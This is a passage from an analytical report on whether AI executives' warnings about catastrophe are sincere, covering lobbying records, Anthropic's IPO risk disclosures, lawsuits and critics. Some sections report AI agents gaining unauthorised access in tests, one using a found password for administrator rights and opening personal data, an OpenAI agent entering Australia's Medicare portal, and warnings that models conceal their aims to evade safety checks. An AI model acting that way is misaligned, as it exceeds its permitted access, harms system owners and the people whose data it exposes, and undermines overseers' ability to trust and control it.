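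Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic will host outside evaluators whatever its rivals do, but will not slow down alone. That was a fair reading of the filing in October. Five weeks later, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model, so it was willing to do a little more alone than Mowshowitz had inferred.

### The evidence in *Musk v. OpenAI*

Musk's lawsuit made some of OpenAI's earliest private plans public. When the founders announced the company on 11 December 2015, they said they would strongly encourage researchers to publish their work. On 2 January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk and the other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He thought openness would help with recruitment in the meantime, and Musk replied, "Yup."

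OpenAI released this exchange in 2024 to show that Musk had agreed. Sutskever justified secrecy on safety grounds, saying that an unscrupulous group with enough computers might use published research to build something dangerous. He sent the email only three weeks after the announcement, so the founders probably had not changed their minds in between. They left something important out of the announcement, but they did not break a promise, because they had never said they would publish everything forever.

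The court file also contains private notes that Brockman wrote in 2017, when the founders were arguing about turning OpenAI into a business. He did not want to tell Musk that they were committed to the nonprofit, because if they set up a for-profit company three months later, "it was a lie". Musk's lawyers treated the notes as evidence of deceit, but the notes can also be read as Brockman trying to avoid deceiving him. OpenAI argued that Musk had himself wanted a for-profit company, provided he controlled it. Invezz's *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed* (2026) reports that Altman testified at the trial that Musk had at one point sought a 90% stake in OpenAI and had proposed folding it into Tesla.

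The trial in Oakland, California, lasted three weeks. On 18 May 2026, after deliberating for two hours, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its first years, said he would appeal.

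Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, stresses that the jury did not rule on the merits, so the verdict does not settle whether OpenAI's founders misled Musk. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* notes that much of the questioning concerned Altman's honesty. But the dispute was about money, control and the purpose of a charity, and what the founders planned in 2016 and 2017 is weak evidence of how OpenAI treats catastrophic risk today.

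### What the companies asked lawmakers for

Company leaders have supported regulation in general terms since at least 2020, when Pichai wrote that AI was too important not to regulate. Two measures forced the companies to take a position on specific rules. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In 2025 the European Union issued a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply with its AI Act, the world's first comprehensive AI law.

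| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | EU code of practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed it and asked for federal rules | Signed |
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then cautiously favoured it | Signed |
| Google | Objected to it | Signed |
| Meta | Objected to it | Refused to sign |
| xAI | Musk supported it | Signed only the chapter on safety and security |

**OpenAI** has the most changeable record. In June 2023, a month after Altman told senators that he favoured licences, TIME revealed that in 2022 the company had urged European officials not to classify general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the AI Act. This lobbying can be explained fairly well as an objection to the Act's details. The high-risk category brought heavy obligations and was mainly designed for particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, so someone could oppose putting GPT-3 in it while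 wanting licences for much more powerful models.

The same explanation is weaker for SB 1047. OpenAI's main objections in August 2024 were that frontier AI needed federal rules and that a state law would drive engineers out of California. But by May 2025 Altman opposed federal approval for powerful models too. Kokotajlo and another former employee, William Saunders, had complained in 2024 that Altman kept calling for regulation but "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it". They had a point about SB 1047, though Altman may have changed his mind about licensing by 2025.

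OpenAI also wanted the federal government to override state AI laws (*pre-emption*), and asked the White House for relief from such laws in March 2025. That summer it did not endorse SB 53, a narrower California bill that mostly required developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It asked Newsom to treat companies that already met federal or European standards as complying with the state's rules. OpenAI had a genuine objection to details, because companies dislike filing the same information several times, and it welcomed the law after Newsom signed it.

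In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, including independent assessments. That same week, Bores accused it of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI's preference for a single national system could explain both positions. Legislators can test that explanation by checking whether OpenAI lobbies for mandatory audits in a federal bill as hard as Bores says it opposes them in the states.

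*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that in mid-September OpenAI remained the strongest supporter of the Senate Commerce Committee's bipartisan talks on an AI bill, while Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the talks would let the industry police itself. Supporting a federal bill is consistent with OpenAI's public statements, but whether supporting this one was consistent with them depends on how strict the final text is.

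A donation by OpenAI's president is harder to reconcile with the company's statements. In 2025, Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). The committee supports national rules instead of differing state ones. It made Bores its first target because he had sponsored New York's RAISE Act, which requires safety frameworks and incident reports. OpenAI expressed support for the final version of RAISE in December 2025, so its president was funding a campaign against the sponsor of a law his company backed. The gift was personal, and Brockman may disagree with his colleagues, but a legislator would have reason to ask him about it.

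**Anthropic**'s lobbying has mostly matched its public statements, though its positions have changed. In July 2024 it asked California to drop a planned state agency from SB 1047 and to limit the state's power to act before a model had caused harm. After lawmakers made changes, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that the company was not certain. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. Earlier that year, its co-founder Jack Clark criticised a version of RAISE because he feared it could impose large fines for minor violations.

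In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had helped pass SB 53, RAISE and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. He now wanted Congress to go much further and require outside testing of frontier models for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Under his proposal, the government could block a release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. Two years earlier, Anthropic had tried to limit this kind of power to act before harm occurs.

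Amodei attributes the company's change of position to new evidence. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, it was unclear how to test for the risks, so early rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. The hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview then convinced him that the risks had arrived. His explanation is plausible, because the company announced its change of position and now asks for stricter rules on itself. But waiting for clear evidence also meant missing a chance to learn from earlier rules. If SB 1047 had become law, its yearly outside audits would have begun in January 2026, and California would have had a few months of experience with them by the time Amodei called for outside testing nationwide.

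Anthropic's political funding matches its public position. The company opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in 2025, which the Senate then rejected 99 to 1. In February 2026 the company gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's proposals on model testing and job losses.

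After Pichai's statement, **Google** asked for narrower rules. It objected to SB 1047 in 2024, and in March 2025 it asked the White House to support federal legislation that would prevent a patchwork of state laws on frontier AI. This did not contradict Pichai, who had always said that regulation should be sensible and proportionate, but his support was general enough to fit almost any position on a particular bill.

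**Meta** has spent heavily to oppose strict rules. On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "rigorous about mitigating these risks". Twelve days earlier the company had refused to sign the EU code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. In August Meta set up a committee to support California candidates who favoured lighter AI regulation, and it soon put tens of millions of dollars into that committee and a national counterpart. Objections to the code's details could explain the refusal to sign, but not the election spending, which supports politicians who are likely to vote against many different rules. Zuckerberg might believe that companies can manage the dangers better than governments, but if so, he should tell legislators that.

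**Musk** supported California's SB 1047 although it would have applied to his own company, xAI. He called it a "tough call" that would upset some people. He then spent more than $250 million to help elect Trump, who on his first day back in office revoked an order requiring developers to share safety test results with the government. Musk had many other reasons to support Trump, so the spending is poor evidence of what he thinks about AI rules. But it probably did more to weaken federal oversight than his statement did to help the California bill.

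### What investors learned about catastrophe

Amodei testified to the Senate in July 2023 that AI systems acting by themselves might eventually threaten humanity, but he gave no date or probability. He has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). In its October 2026 S-1 filing, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern.

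Anthropic's IPO filing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay (2026), *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Many of the risks are ordinary, such as losing staff or running short of chips. The risk section is almost 70,000 words long, more than four times the length of the one in Meta's IPO filing, according to a chart in Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

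The filing is most useful to legislators where Anthropic describes how its safeguards could fail. According to Nolan, the company warned that its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research. A misaligned model could therefore undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of later models. Models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, partly by concealing their aims, so Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Mills adds that agents could do so much unsupervised work that human reviewers could not keep up.

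Anthropic also told investors that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole insurance industry, could cover the losses from a catastrophic AI accident. This bears on Hawley's question to OpenAI about who is liable when AI goes rogue. If neither a company nor its insurers could pay, the threat of lawsuits would protect the public much less than it does with ordinary products.

The filing includes no estimate of how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. Mowshowitz complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment as a fairly ordinary problem and plays down the danger. If given as an answer in a hearing, the warning to investors would count as a general admission. The filing is longer than Amodei's public statements but vaguer about extinction, and his figure of 10% to 25% is much more informative.

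The law helps to explain the length of the risk warnings. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue a company whose filing leaves out an important fact, and they do not have to prove that it meant to mislead them. A prosecutor who charges a witness with lying to Congress has to prove that the witness knowingly and wilfully said something false. Companies therefore have a strong reason to tell investors about every danger they can think of, and a much weaker one to tell legislators. Because lawyers add remote dangers for protection, the warnings are also less reliable as evidence of what a company expects.

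In September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement had begun. Anthropic amended the filing on 2 November, and *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026) ("Anthropic warns that recursive self-improvement is close"), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the new passages. In them, the company told investors that none of its existing models had crossed the self-improvement threshold in its scaling policy, but that it might reach the threshold soon, judging by internal estimates and what it expected of its next models.

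The two statements are compatible if Amodei meant that AI already speeds up research, since the policy sets a higher threshold of dramatically faster progress. Legislators who read only the essay might think AI had already met that threshold, while investors who read only the amendment might think it had not. According to IT之家, Anthropic also admitted that it had failed to notice some large increases in the speed of its research when they happened, and might fail again. The admission is serious because the company's safety policy depends on recognising such changes in time. Anthropic added that it was considering revising the policy to keep people in charge of frontier development.

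### Incidents and the Medicare breach

Company documents also disclose things that have already gone wrong. Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. In one case, according to Mills, a model found a password and used it to get administrator access. It then collected more passwords, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks or trying to avoid oversight.

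Fortune reported that by mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them dating from May or June. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, told Axios in September that he wanted a formal policy on when to publish such cases, but that "right now we don't have one". He said other companies were in the same position. Without a policy, OpenAI decides case by case which incidents to disclose and when.

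The most embarrassing case involved Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. An OpenAI research model entered a restricted Medicare statistics portal on 18 June, and the company told Services Australia, the agency that runs the scheme, on 10 September. These dates come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI made several statements about transparency and earlier incidents before it gave that notice:

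| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The model enters the Medicare portal |
| 31 August | OpenAI's reply to Casar acknowledges earlier unauthorised activity in May and June, but gives no number |
| 6 September | OpenAI writes that transparency about incidents is "necessary, but not sufficient" |
| 9 September | Blumenthal asks for a list of every incident in which its agents escaped containment |
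| 10 September | OpenAI notifies Services Australia |
| 23 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes the breach public |

Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the agent opened both public and non-public files. *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026) quotes Albanese as saying that nobody believed the agent had reached personal information "at this stage". OpenAI's own review also found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records. However, Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

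Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Altman he was disappointed with how long the disclosure had taken. The delay is the main complaint in Kobie (2026), *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*. Albanese's own announcement came almost two weeks after OpenAI notified the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worry among officials in Canberra.

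An ongoing investigation explains part of OpenAI's delay. After the Hugging Face breach in July, the company had to search months of records for similar incidents, and it may have discovered this one long after 18 June. It also had to work out what the model had done before it could publish a reliable account. But a victim needs a private warning much sooner than the public needs a full report, so that it can close the gap and check its own records. OpenAI acted within a few weeks if it discovered the access in late August, but the 12-week delay is very hard to defend if one of its teams knew in June. Trade secrets don't justify the delay in either case, because the company could have warned the agency without revealing how it trains its models.

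If the company already knew on 31 August about the breach of Medicare, a foreign government's system, its reply to Casar's questions left that out. Kokotajlo told senators that there had been several rogue swarms and that METR could investigate only one of them. He compared this to letting an inspector into Jurassic Park to investigate one worker's death but forbidding questions about the other dinosaur escapes.

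### The leaders' own words in court

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing or releasing new frontier models. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, represented by Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) presents the case as a way to stop systems that spread bioweapons and cyberattacks.

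The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), they list five practices they consider unlawful, including recursive self-improvement and the development of AGI or superintelligence. When the groups filed the complaint, no court had ruled on these allegations and none of the companies had responded.

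The advocacy groups' complaint uses executives' warnings and examples of cyberattacks by AI systems as evidence. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) quotes the complaint's central accusation, that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products "as inevitable". The replaceability argument can thus be used against the companies, because a leader who tells the public that dangerous AI is coming anyway also admits knowing about the danger.

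Courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's own statements as evidence, and the warnings could help show that the companies knew of the risk. But the warnings do not show that building AI is illegal, since many legal products are dangerous. The groups also have to show that they lost money or property because of the companies' conduct. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it held that an organisation can count as a loss the staff time it had to divert to deal with an unlawful practice. Even so, a judge may be reluctant to halt a whole industry when Congress has chosen not to.

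The suit may make executives less candid, because a chief executive who gives a senator a probability of extinction can now expect to see it quoted in a legal complaint. Amodei and Altman have said more in public about catastrophe than Zuckerberg or Pichai, so the plaintiffs have more of their statements to quote.

If the case survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, the plaintiffs could also demand internal plans and safety records and question executives under oath for hours, without the five-minute limit of a House hearing. Musk's lawsuit made the founders' private emails and notes public in this way, even though he lost.

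## Whether the warnings are sincere, self-serving or both

The nonprofits suing the AI companies treat their leaders' warnings as admissions of a real danger. Other critics think the warnings are a way to sell AI, or to control how governments regulate it. There are four main explanations of why a company would warn people about its own product, and each leads to different expectations about what else it will do:

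| Explanation | What one should then observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere belief | Leaders gave similar warnings before they had anything to sell, and they accept costs because of them | Warnings that stop when they become expensive, or colleagues who say the leaders don't mean them |
| Marketing | Warnings that stress the product's power and come mostly before launches and share sales | Warnings that put off customers, or rivals with as much to sell who play the danger down |
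| Shaping regulation | Support for rules that cost competitors more than the company, and resistance to rules that bind it | Support for rules that would slow the company down most |
| Motivated reasoning | Real worry, combined with a fresh reason to continue whenever the evidence gets worse | Keeping a promise to stop when stopping is expensive |

People engaged in *motivated reasoning* come to believe what suits them without noticing, so they can still be sincere. The other explanations can overlap too. A founder may fear a catastrophe while the company's lobbyists use that fear to help pass a bill they like.

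### Danger as advertising

In April 2026 AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated decision-making, published one of the fullest versions of the accusation that the warnings are self-serving, *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026). It starts with the American cigarette executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. They responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, and other industries copied them. Even the nuclear industry always played down the chance of a disaster. AI executives do the reverse and talk about future catastrophes. Kayser-Bril thinks this talk both makes present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small and suggests that only the people who make the systems can control them.

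Kayser-Bril points out that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, and that none of them observed it. He also accuses Musk of having used distraction before, by promoting the hyperloop, a theoretical transport system, to block a planned high-speed railway in California. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the statement on extinction that Altman and Amodei had signed in May. Seconds later she praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed, and within months, according to Kayser-Bril, she was pushing to weaken much of the AI Act.

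Kayser-Bril has no direct evidence of a plan. He thinks executives probably noticed how well the story worked and pushed ahead, without any secret meeting. Altman and Amodei did not sign the March 2023 letter, while Bengio and Russell, who had no AI products to protect, did. The AI Act also fits his account poorly, because if the companies meant talk of catastrophe to spare them regulation, it did not work there. The Commission's 2021 draft had no special rules for general-purpose models, but the final law requires developers of the most powerful ones to assess and reduce systemic risks.

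Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes a similar complaint in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). She says existential risk has again drawn attention away from present dangers, such as military AI systems that help to kill people.

The timing of some warnings looks like marketing. Anthropic proposed an option to pause in June 2026, days after it filed for its share sale and two months after it announced that Mythos was too good at finding software flaws for public release. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the proposal was "a genuine call to slow down". Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were all joining a "hype train". Quartz wrote that Amodei's January essay also read as "a positioning statement". But Anthropic releases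 models and raises money so often that almost any warning would come close to one or the other.

Most leaders of the richest technology companies have played down the danger of AI. One would expect them to emphasise it if talk of extinction sold AI. Huang told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, said in 2018 that the idea of an AI overlord was "overhyped". According to Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do harm. These companies had other products to sell, so they may have had less to gain than a start-up from seeming frighteningly powerful. Even so, their behaviour counts against the idea that the whole industry invented the danger as a sales pitch.

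### Rules that suit the company

*Regulatory capture* happens when the rules for an industry come to serve the companies in it. In October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote publicly about his fear of AI, Sacks accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" that was damaging start-ups. Briefs Finance's *Anthropic CEO Fires Back After Trump Officials Call Company "Fear-Mongers"* (2025) reports that Amodei published a statement in reply. AllMind's *Anthropic CEO claps back after Trump officials accuse firm of AI fear-mongering* reports that he cited a $200 million agreement with the Defense Department and the company's support for SB 53.

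Sacks's accusation has some economic logic, because safety rules often cost large and small companies about the same amount. A compliance cost of $50 million a year would be 10% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but only about 0.1% for Anthropic at its mid-2026 revenue rate. But SB 53 is a poor example, because its main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million, which leaves start-ups almost untouched.

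Karpf's version of the accusation is harder to answer, because he believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, which he does not believe of Altman or Musk. But he argues that Amodei's proposals "all benefit Anthropic", since they would make rivals adopt testing that Anthropic already does, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way. He also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent, because Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year and an evaluator who earns a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its fraud came to light. He would prefer the Federal Trade Commission to enforce existing law more aggressively.

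Anthropic's share offering reveals less about Amodei's priorities than Karpf thinks. Karpf argues that it shows which of Amodei's aims comes first, because Anthropic was preparing to tell investors about a potential market of $30 trillion while saying that the technology was moving too fast. But someone who sincerely believed that a careful company had to stay at the frontier would also want the money. OpenAI postponed its own offering, so Karpf's test would make Altman look more worried than Amodei, the reverse of what Karpf thinks. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons to wait.

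Some of the rules Amodei now wants would hurt Anthropic more than its weaker rivals. If the government could block dangerous models, or make companies wait before using a much better model for research, the restrictions would usually affect the leading company first and give the others time to catch up. A company trying to protect its lead would be unlikely to choose those rules.

Two Democratic senators have raised a different doubt about Anthropic's sincerity. In October 2026 Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal asked the administration to explain how a mandatory review of frontier models had become voluntary. 李 reports in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策* ("Republicans attack talk of AI danger, Democrats question Big Tech's influence on Trump's AI policy") that a White House office's May draft would have required a 60-day government evaluation and then 75 days of testing with a limited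 group of users. The government could have blocked the release of any model whose risks it found unacceptable. The senators cited press reports that executives at Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had objected, after which the government narrowed the plan and made it voluntary. Zuckerberg and Musk then reportedly complained to Trump, and the testing window fell from 90 days to 30.

If the reports are right, Anthropic opposed a mandatory review weeks before Amodei publicly called for one. It may have objected to the details, such as who would run the tests. The senators asked for the companies' correspondence with officials, which would show whether Anthropic wanted a better review or no review at all.

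If Anthropic is trying to capture its regulators, it is having little success. In August 2026 Amodei endorsed a regulator modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. Sacks said Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", referring to the state offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation. When Amodei set out his proposals for legislation in November, Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

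### Moreno, Bessent and Trump

Senator Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, wrote to Amodei on 5 October 2026, a few weeks before Anthropic sold its shares. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) quotes much of the letter. Moreno wrote that he did not understand how Amodei could ask Americans to invest their savings while "warning those same Americans that your product could ultimately lead to their extinction". He cited Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate, and Amodei's remark to CNN that he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him". He also wrote that Amodei had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%. Moreno called such comments "panic-inducing" and wanted Amodei to talk more about how AI could improve lives and strengthen national security.

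Amodei does not seem to have answered Moreno's question publicly, but if Anthropic's leaders believe in the danger, securities law gives them a strong reason to tell investors about it, as the company did in its public filing three weeks later. Moreno's complaint is also hard to reconcile with the accusation of hype, since he thinks the warnings alarm the people Anthropic is supposedly trying to impress. The complaint and the accusation could both be partly true, because a product that frightens the public may still attract investors. Moreno mainly asked Amodei to change his emphasis, and gave little reason to think the warnings were false.

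Two days before Moreno's letter, Bessent said that "alarmism without solutions" was "not leadership". He agreed that people at the laboratories had to accept responsibility for the risks. Asked about executives who wanted regulation, he said, "Well, then they should slow down" (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). The criticism about lacking solutions does not fit Amodei, who had published a three-step plan in September. The criticism that executives should slow down is stronger, though Bessent also said that the United States could not lose its lead to China.

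President Trump went much further in posts on 14 September, describing a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, which he said pleased only China, and accusing Amodei of "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". According to *Battle over AI escalates and Trump attacks those demanding restrictions* (Edelson, 2026), he thought the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and intelligent president. He has also called the talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX". These remarks don't address how AI systems behave. In another post he told critics not to "kill the Golden Goose", and he has his own interest in the matter, because AI has driven much of recent American growth and his deals with technology companies tie the economy more closely to their success.

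Amodei has replied to his critics in general terms. In August 2026 he wrote on social media that AI companies "haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world", and that the best answer to the backlash would be "actually curing cancer", according to Semafor's *Amodei addresses AI backlash* (2026). *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called this failure the fairest criticism of the companies, including his own. The next month he told CBS News that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, which suggests he thinks companies have warned people too little. In his September essay, he acknowledged that Anthropic's calls for regulation have brought accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture.

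### Warnings from before the companies

Some of the best evidence that the warnings are sincere comes from before the companies existed. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, wrote in his 2008 doctoral thesis that a superintelligent machine would come close to having absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster. Altman published a blog post on the threat from superhuman AI in February 2015, ten months before he and others announced OpenAI. In a second post, he called for governments to regulate it and thanked Amodei for commenting on drafts. That June he said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies".

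In his November 2026 essay, Amodei traces his work on the risks to a 2016 paper, written five years before Anthropic existed with Chris Olah, later a co-founder of the company, and four other researchers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* is evidence of a long-standing interest, but it mostly deals with accidents on a much smaller scale, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because its designers rewarded it only for moving a box.

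These writings make it very unlikely that the leaders invented the danger to sell chatbots. They are weaker evidence of what the leaders believe now, especially in Altman's case. In May 2015 he was already proposing a new AI laboratory to Musk, so his warnings could have helped him recruit people to it. In November 2023 he told an interviewer that he didn't think everyone was going to go extinct and that "it's going to be great". By late 2026 he was calling for limits on superintelligence. He may have changed his mind as the evidence changed, or said what suited each audience. But if he had been using extinction as advertising, he would probably have mentioned it to the Senate in 2023, when he had the world's attention. His written testimony instead listed privacy, disinformation and economic effects.

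Their staff seem to believe the warnings too. According to Common Dreams, Coxon wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe" their technology could wipe out humanity before 2030. He had just resigned and was accusing the developers of gambling with everyone's lives, so he had little reason to flatter them.

People who don't sell AI have also warned about its dangers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit founded in 2000, studies how to make smarter-than-human AI safe, its chief executive told senators in *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Bourgon, 2023). Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to today's AI, left Google in 2023 so he could talk freely about the dangers. Lina Khan, a critic of large technology companies who was then head of the Federal Trade Commission, put the chance that AI kills everyone at about 15%.

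Such people can have interests too. MIRI, for example, relies on donors who share its worries. Some experts also disagree with the warnings, including Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio. He has long dismissed the fear of extinction, though he spent years as Meta's chief AI scientist. Still, Hinton and Bengio are warning that their own life's work could end in disaster, and neither needs the warning to sell a product.

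### What the warnings have cost

Giving something up is better evidence of a company's beliefs than publishing an essay, which anyone can do. Anthropic's biggest commercial sacrifice may have been its decision not to release Claude before ChatGPT, which then dominated the chatbot market for years. Anthropic knew it was giving up the chance to be first, but it could not have known how much that chance was worth.

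Anthropic took another large risk when it refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government put it on a national security blacklist. According to The American Bazaar (2026), the dispute was easing by June 2026, after Amodei visited the White House in April, and Anthropic had raised $65 billion in the meantime. The refusal therefore did little lasting damage, but Anthropic did not know that when it refused. The refusal is also a partial answer to Shoker, since the company fought the government over military uses of today's AI while it warned about the future. It is only indirect evidence that Amodei fears extinction, because the dispute was about surveillance and weapons.

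Other costs look smaller. Holding back Mythos probably lost Anthropic some sales, but it also showed everyone how capable the model was, and the company's second-quarter revenue still grew 14-fold, to more than $11.5 billion. Anthropic's $20 million gift to a group that supports AI safeguards was about 0.03% of the $65 billion. As evidence of commitment, Amodei told a Council on Foreign Relations event that Anthropic had invested early in *mechanistic interpretability*, which means looking inside models to work out why they behave as they do. The research is valuable, but many companies without safety worries also pay for research that may not make money.

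*Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose sharply on 30 November 2026, the day Amodei called for federal rules and revealed the six-week training delay. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not think caution would ruin the company. OpenAI's spokesperson answered similar doubts by pointing out that the company had paused training of its most advanced models. The pause was a real setback for OpenAI, although it had little choice after its agents broke into another company.

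Together, these sacrifices make it unlikely that the warnings are purely marketing, at least at Anthropic. However, neither company has lost its position as a leading AI developer as a result.

### Believing what allows you to continue

Motivated reasoning fits that pattern better than deceit. Someone who builds AI has no financial reason to believe that it might kill everyone, but has a strong one to believe that careful people can prevent this. Mowshowitz's main frustration with Amodei's essays is that Amodei starts by asserting that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and hardly argues for it. Yet Amodei needs this belief more than any other, because without it he could not justify running Anthropic.

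The founders had also heard objections to their plans. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, say that before OpenAI existed, they or their colleagues told Altman and Musk that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They say they also advised Amodei, before he joined OpenAI, against trying to make AI more powerful by scaling it up. All three went ahead. Anthropic later weakened its promise to pause, which had not yet forced it to stop. Instead of requiring evidence of safety, it would now continue until it had evidence of danger.

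Motivated reasoning is hard to prove here because each of those decisions had a serious argument behind it. A person who wants to continue looks for good reasons to do so and stops looking after finding one. Amodei's change of mind about slowing down in 2026 is some evidence against motivated reasoning, since it was not the convenient conclusion for a company in the lead. But the delay he then chose was short enough for Anthropic to keep its lead.

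A leader can guard against this bias by deciding in advance what evidence would be enough to stop, and letting someone else judge whether that evidence exists. OpenAI did the first of these in 2025, when it said it would "halt further development" if its models reached a "critical" level of capability before strong safeguards were in place. In an August 2026 letter to Altman, Amodei and Zuckerberg, Senator Bernie Sanders argued that AI had reached such a level, and told them to "stand by your words". But OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached that level, so the people judging the evidence are also those who would have to give up the model.

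People who dismiss the danger can deceive themselves just as easily. An investor, a chip seller or a president who depends on the AI boom wants to believe something even simpler, that there is nothing to worry about.

### What motives can settle

Yudkowsky and Soares discuss the accusation of fear-mongering in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page in the online supplement to their book. They say plenty of AI executives tell Congress one thing and write another. But they argue that nobody can learn how smart machines would behave by studying executives' schemes, and that the danger may be real or imaginary whether or not the warnings are profitable. To find out, people have to ask technical questions, such as whether anyone can build an AI that stays friendly after it surpasses human intelligence.

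A founder's motives also don't determine whether the reasons given for building AI are right. The claim that a careful company makes the world safer, for example, could be true even if the founder making it is greedy.

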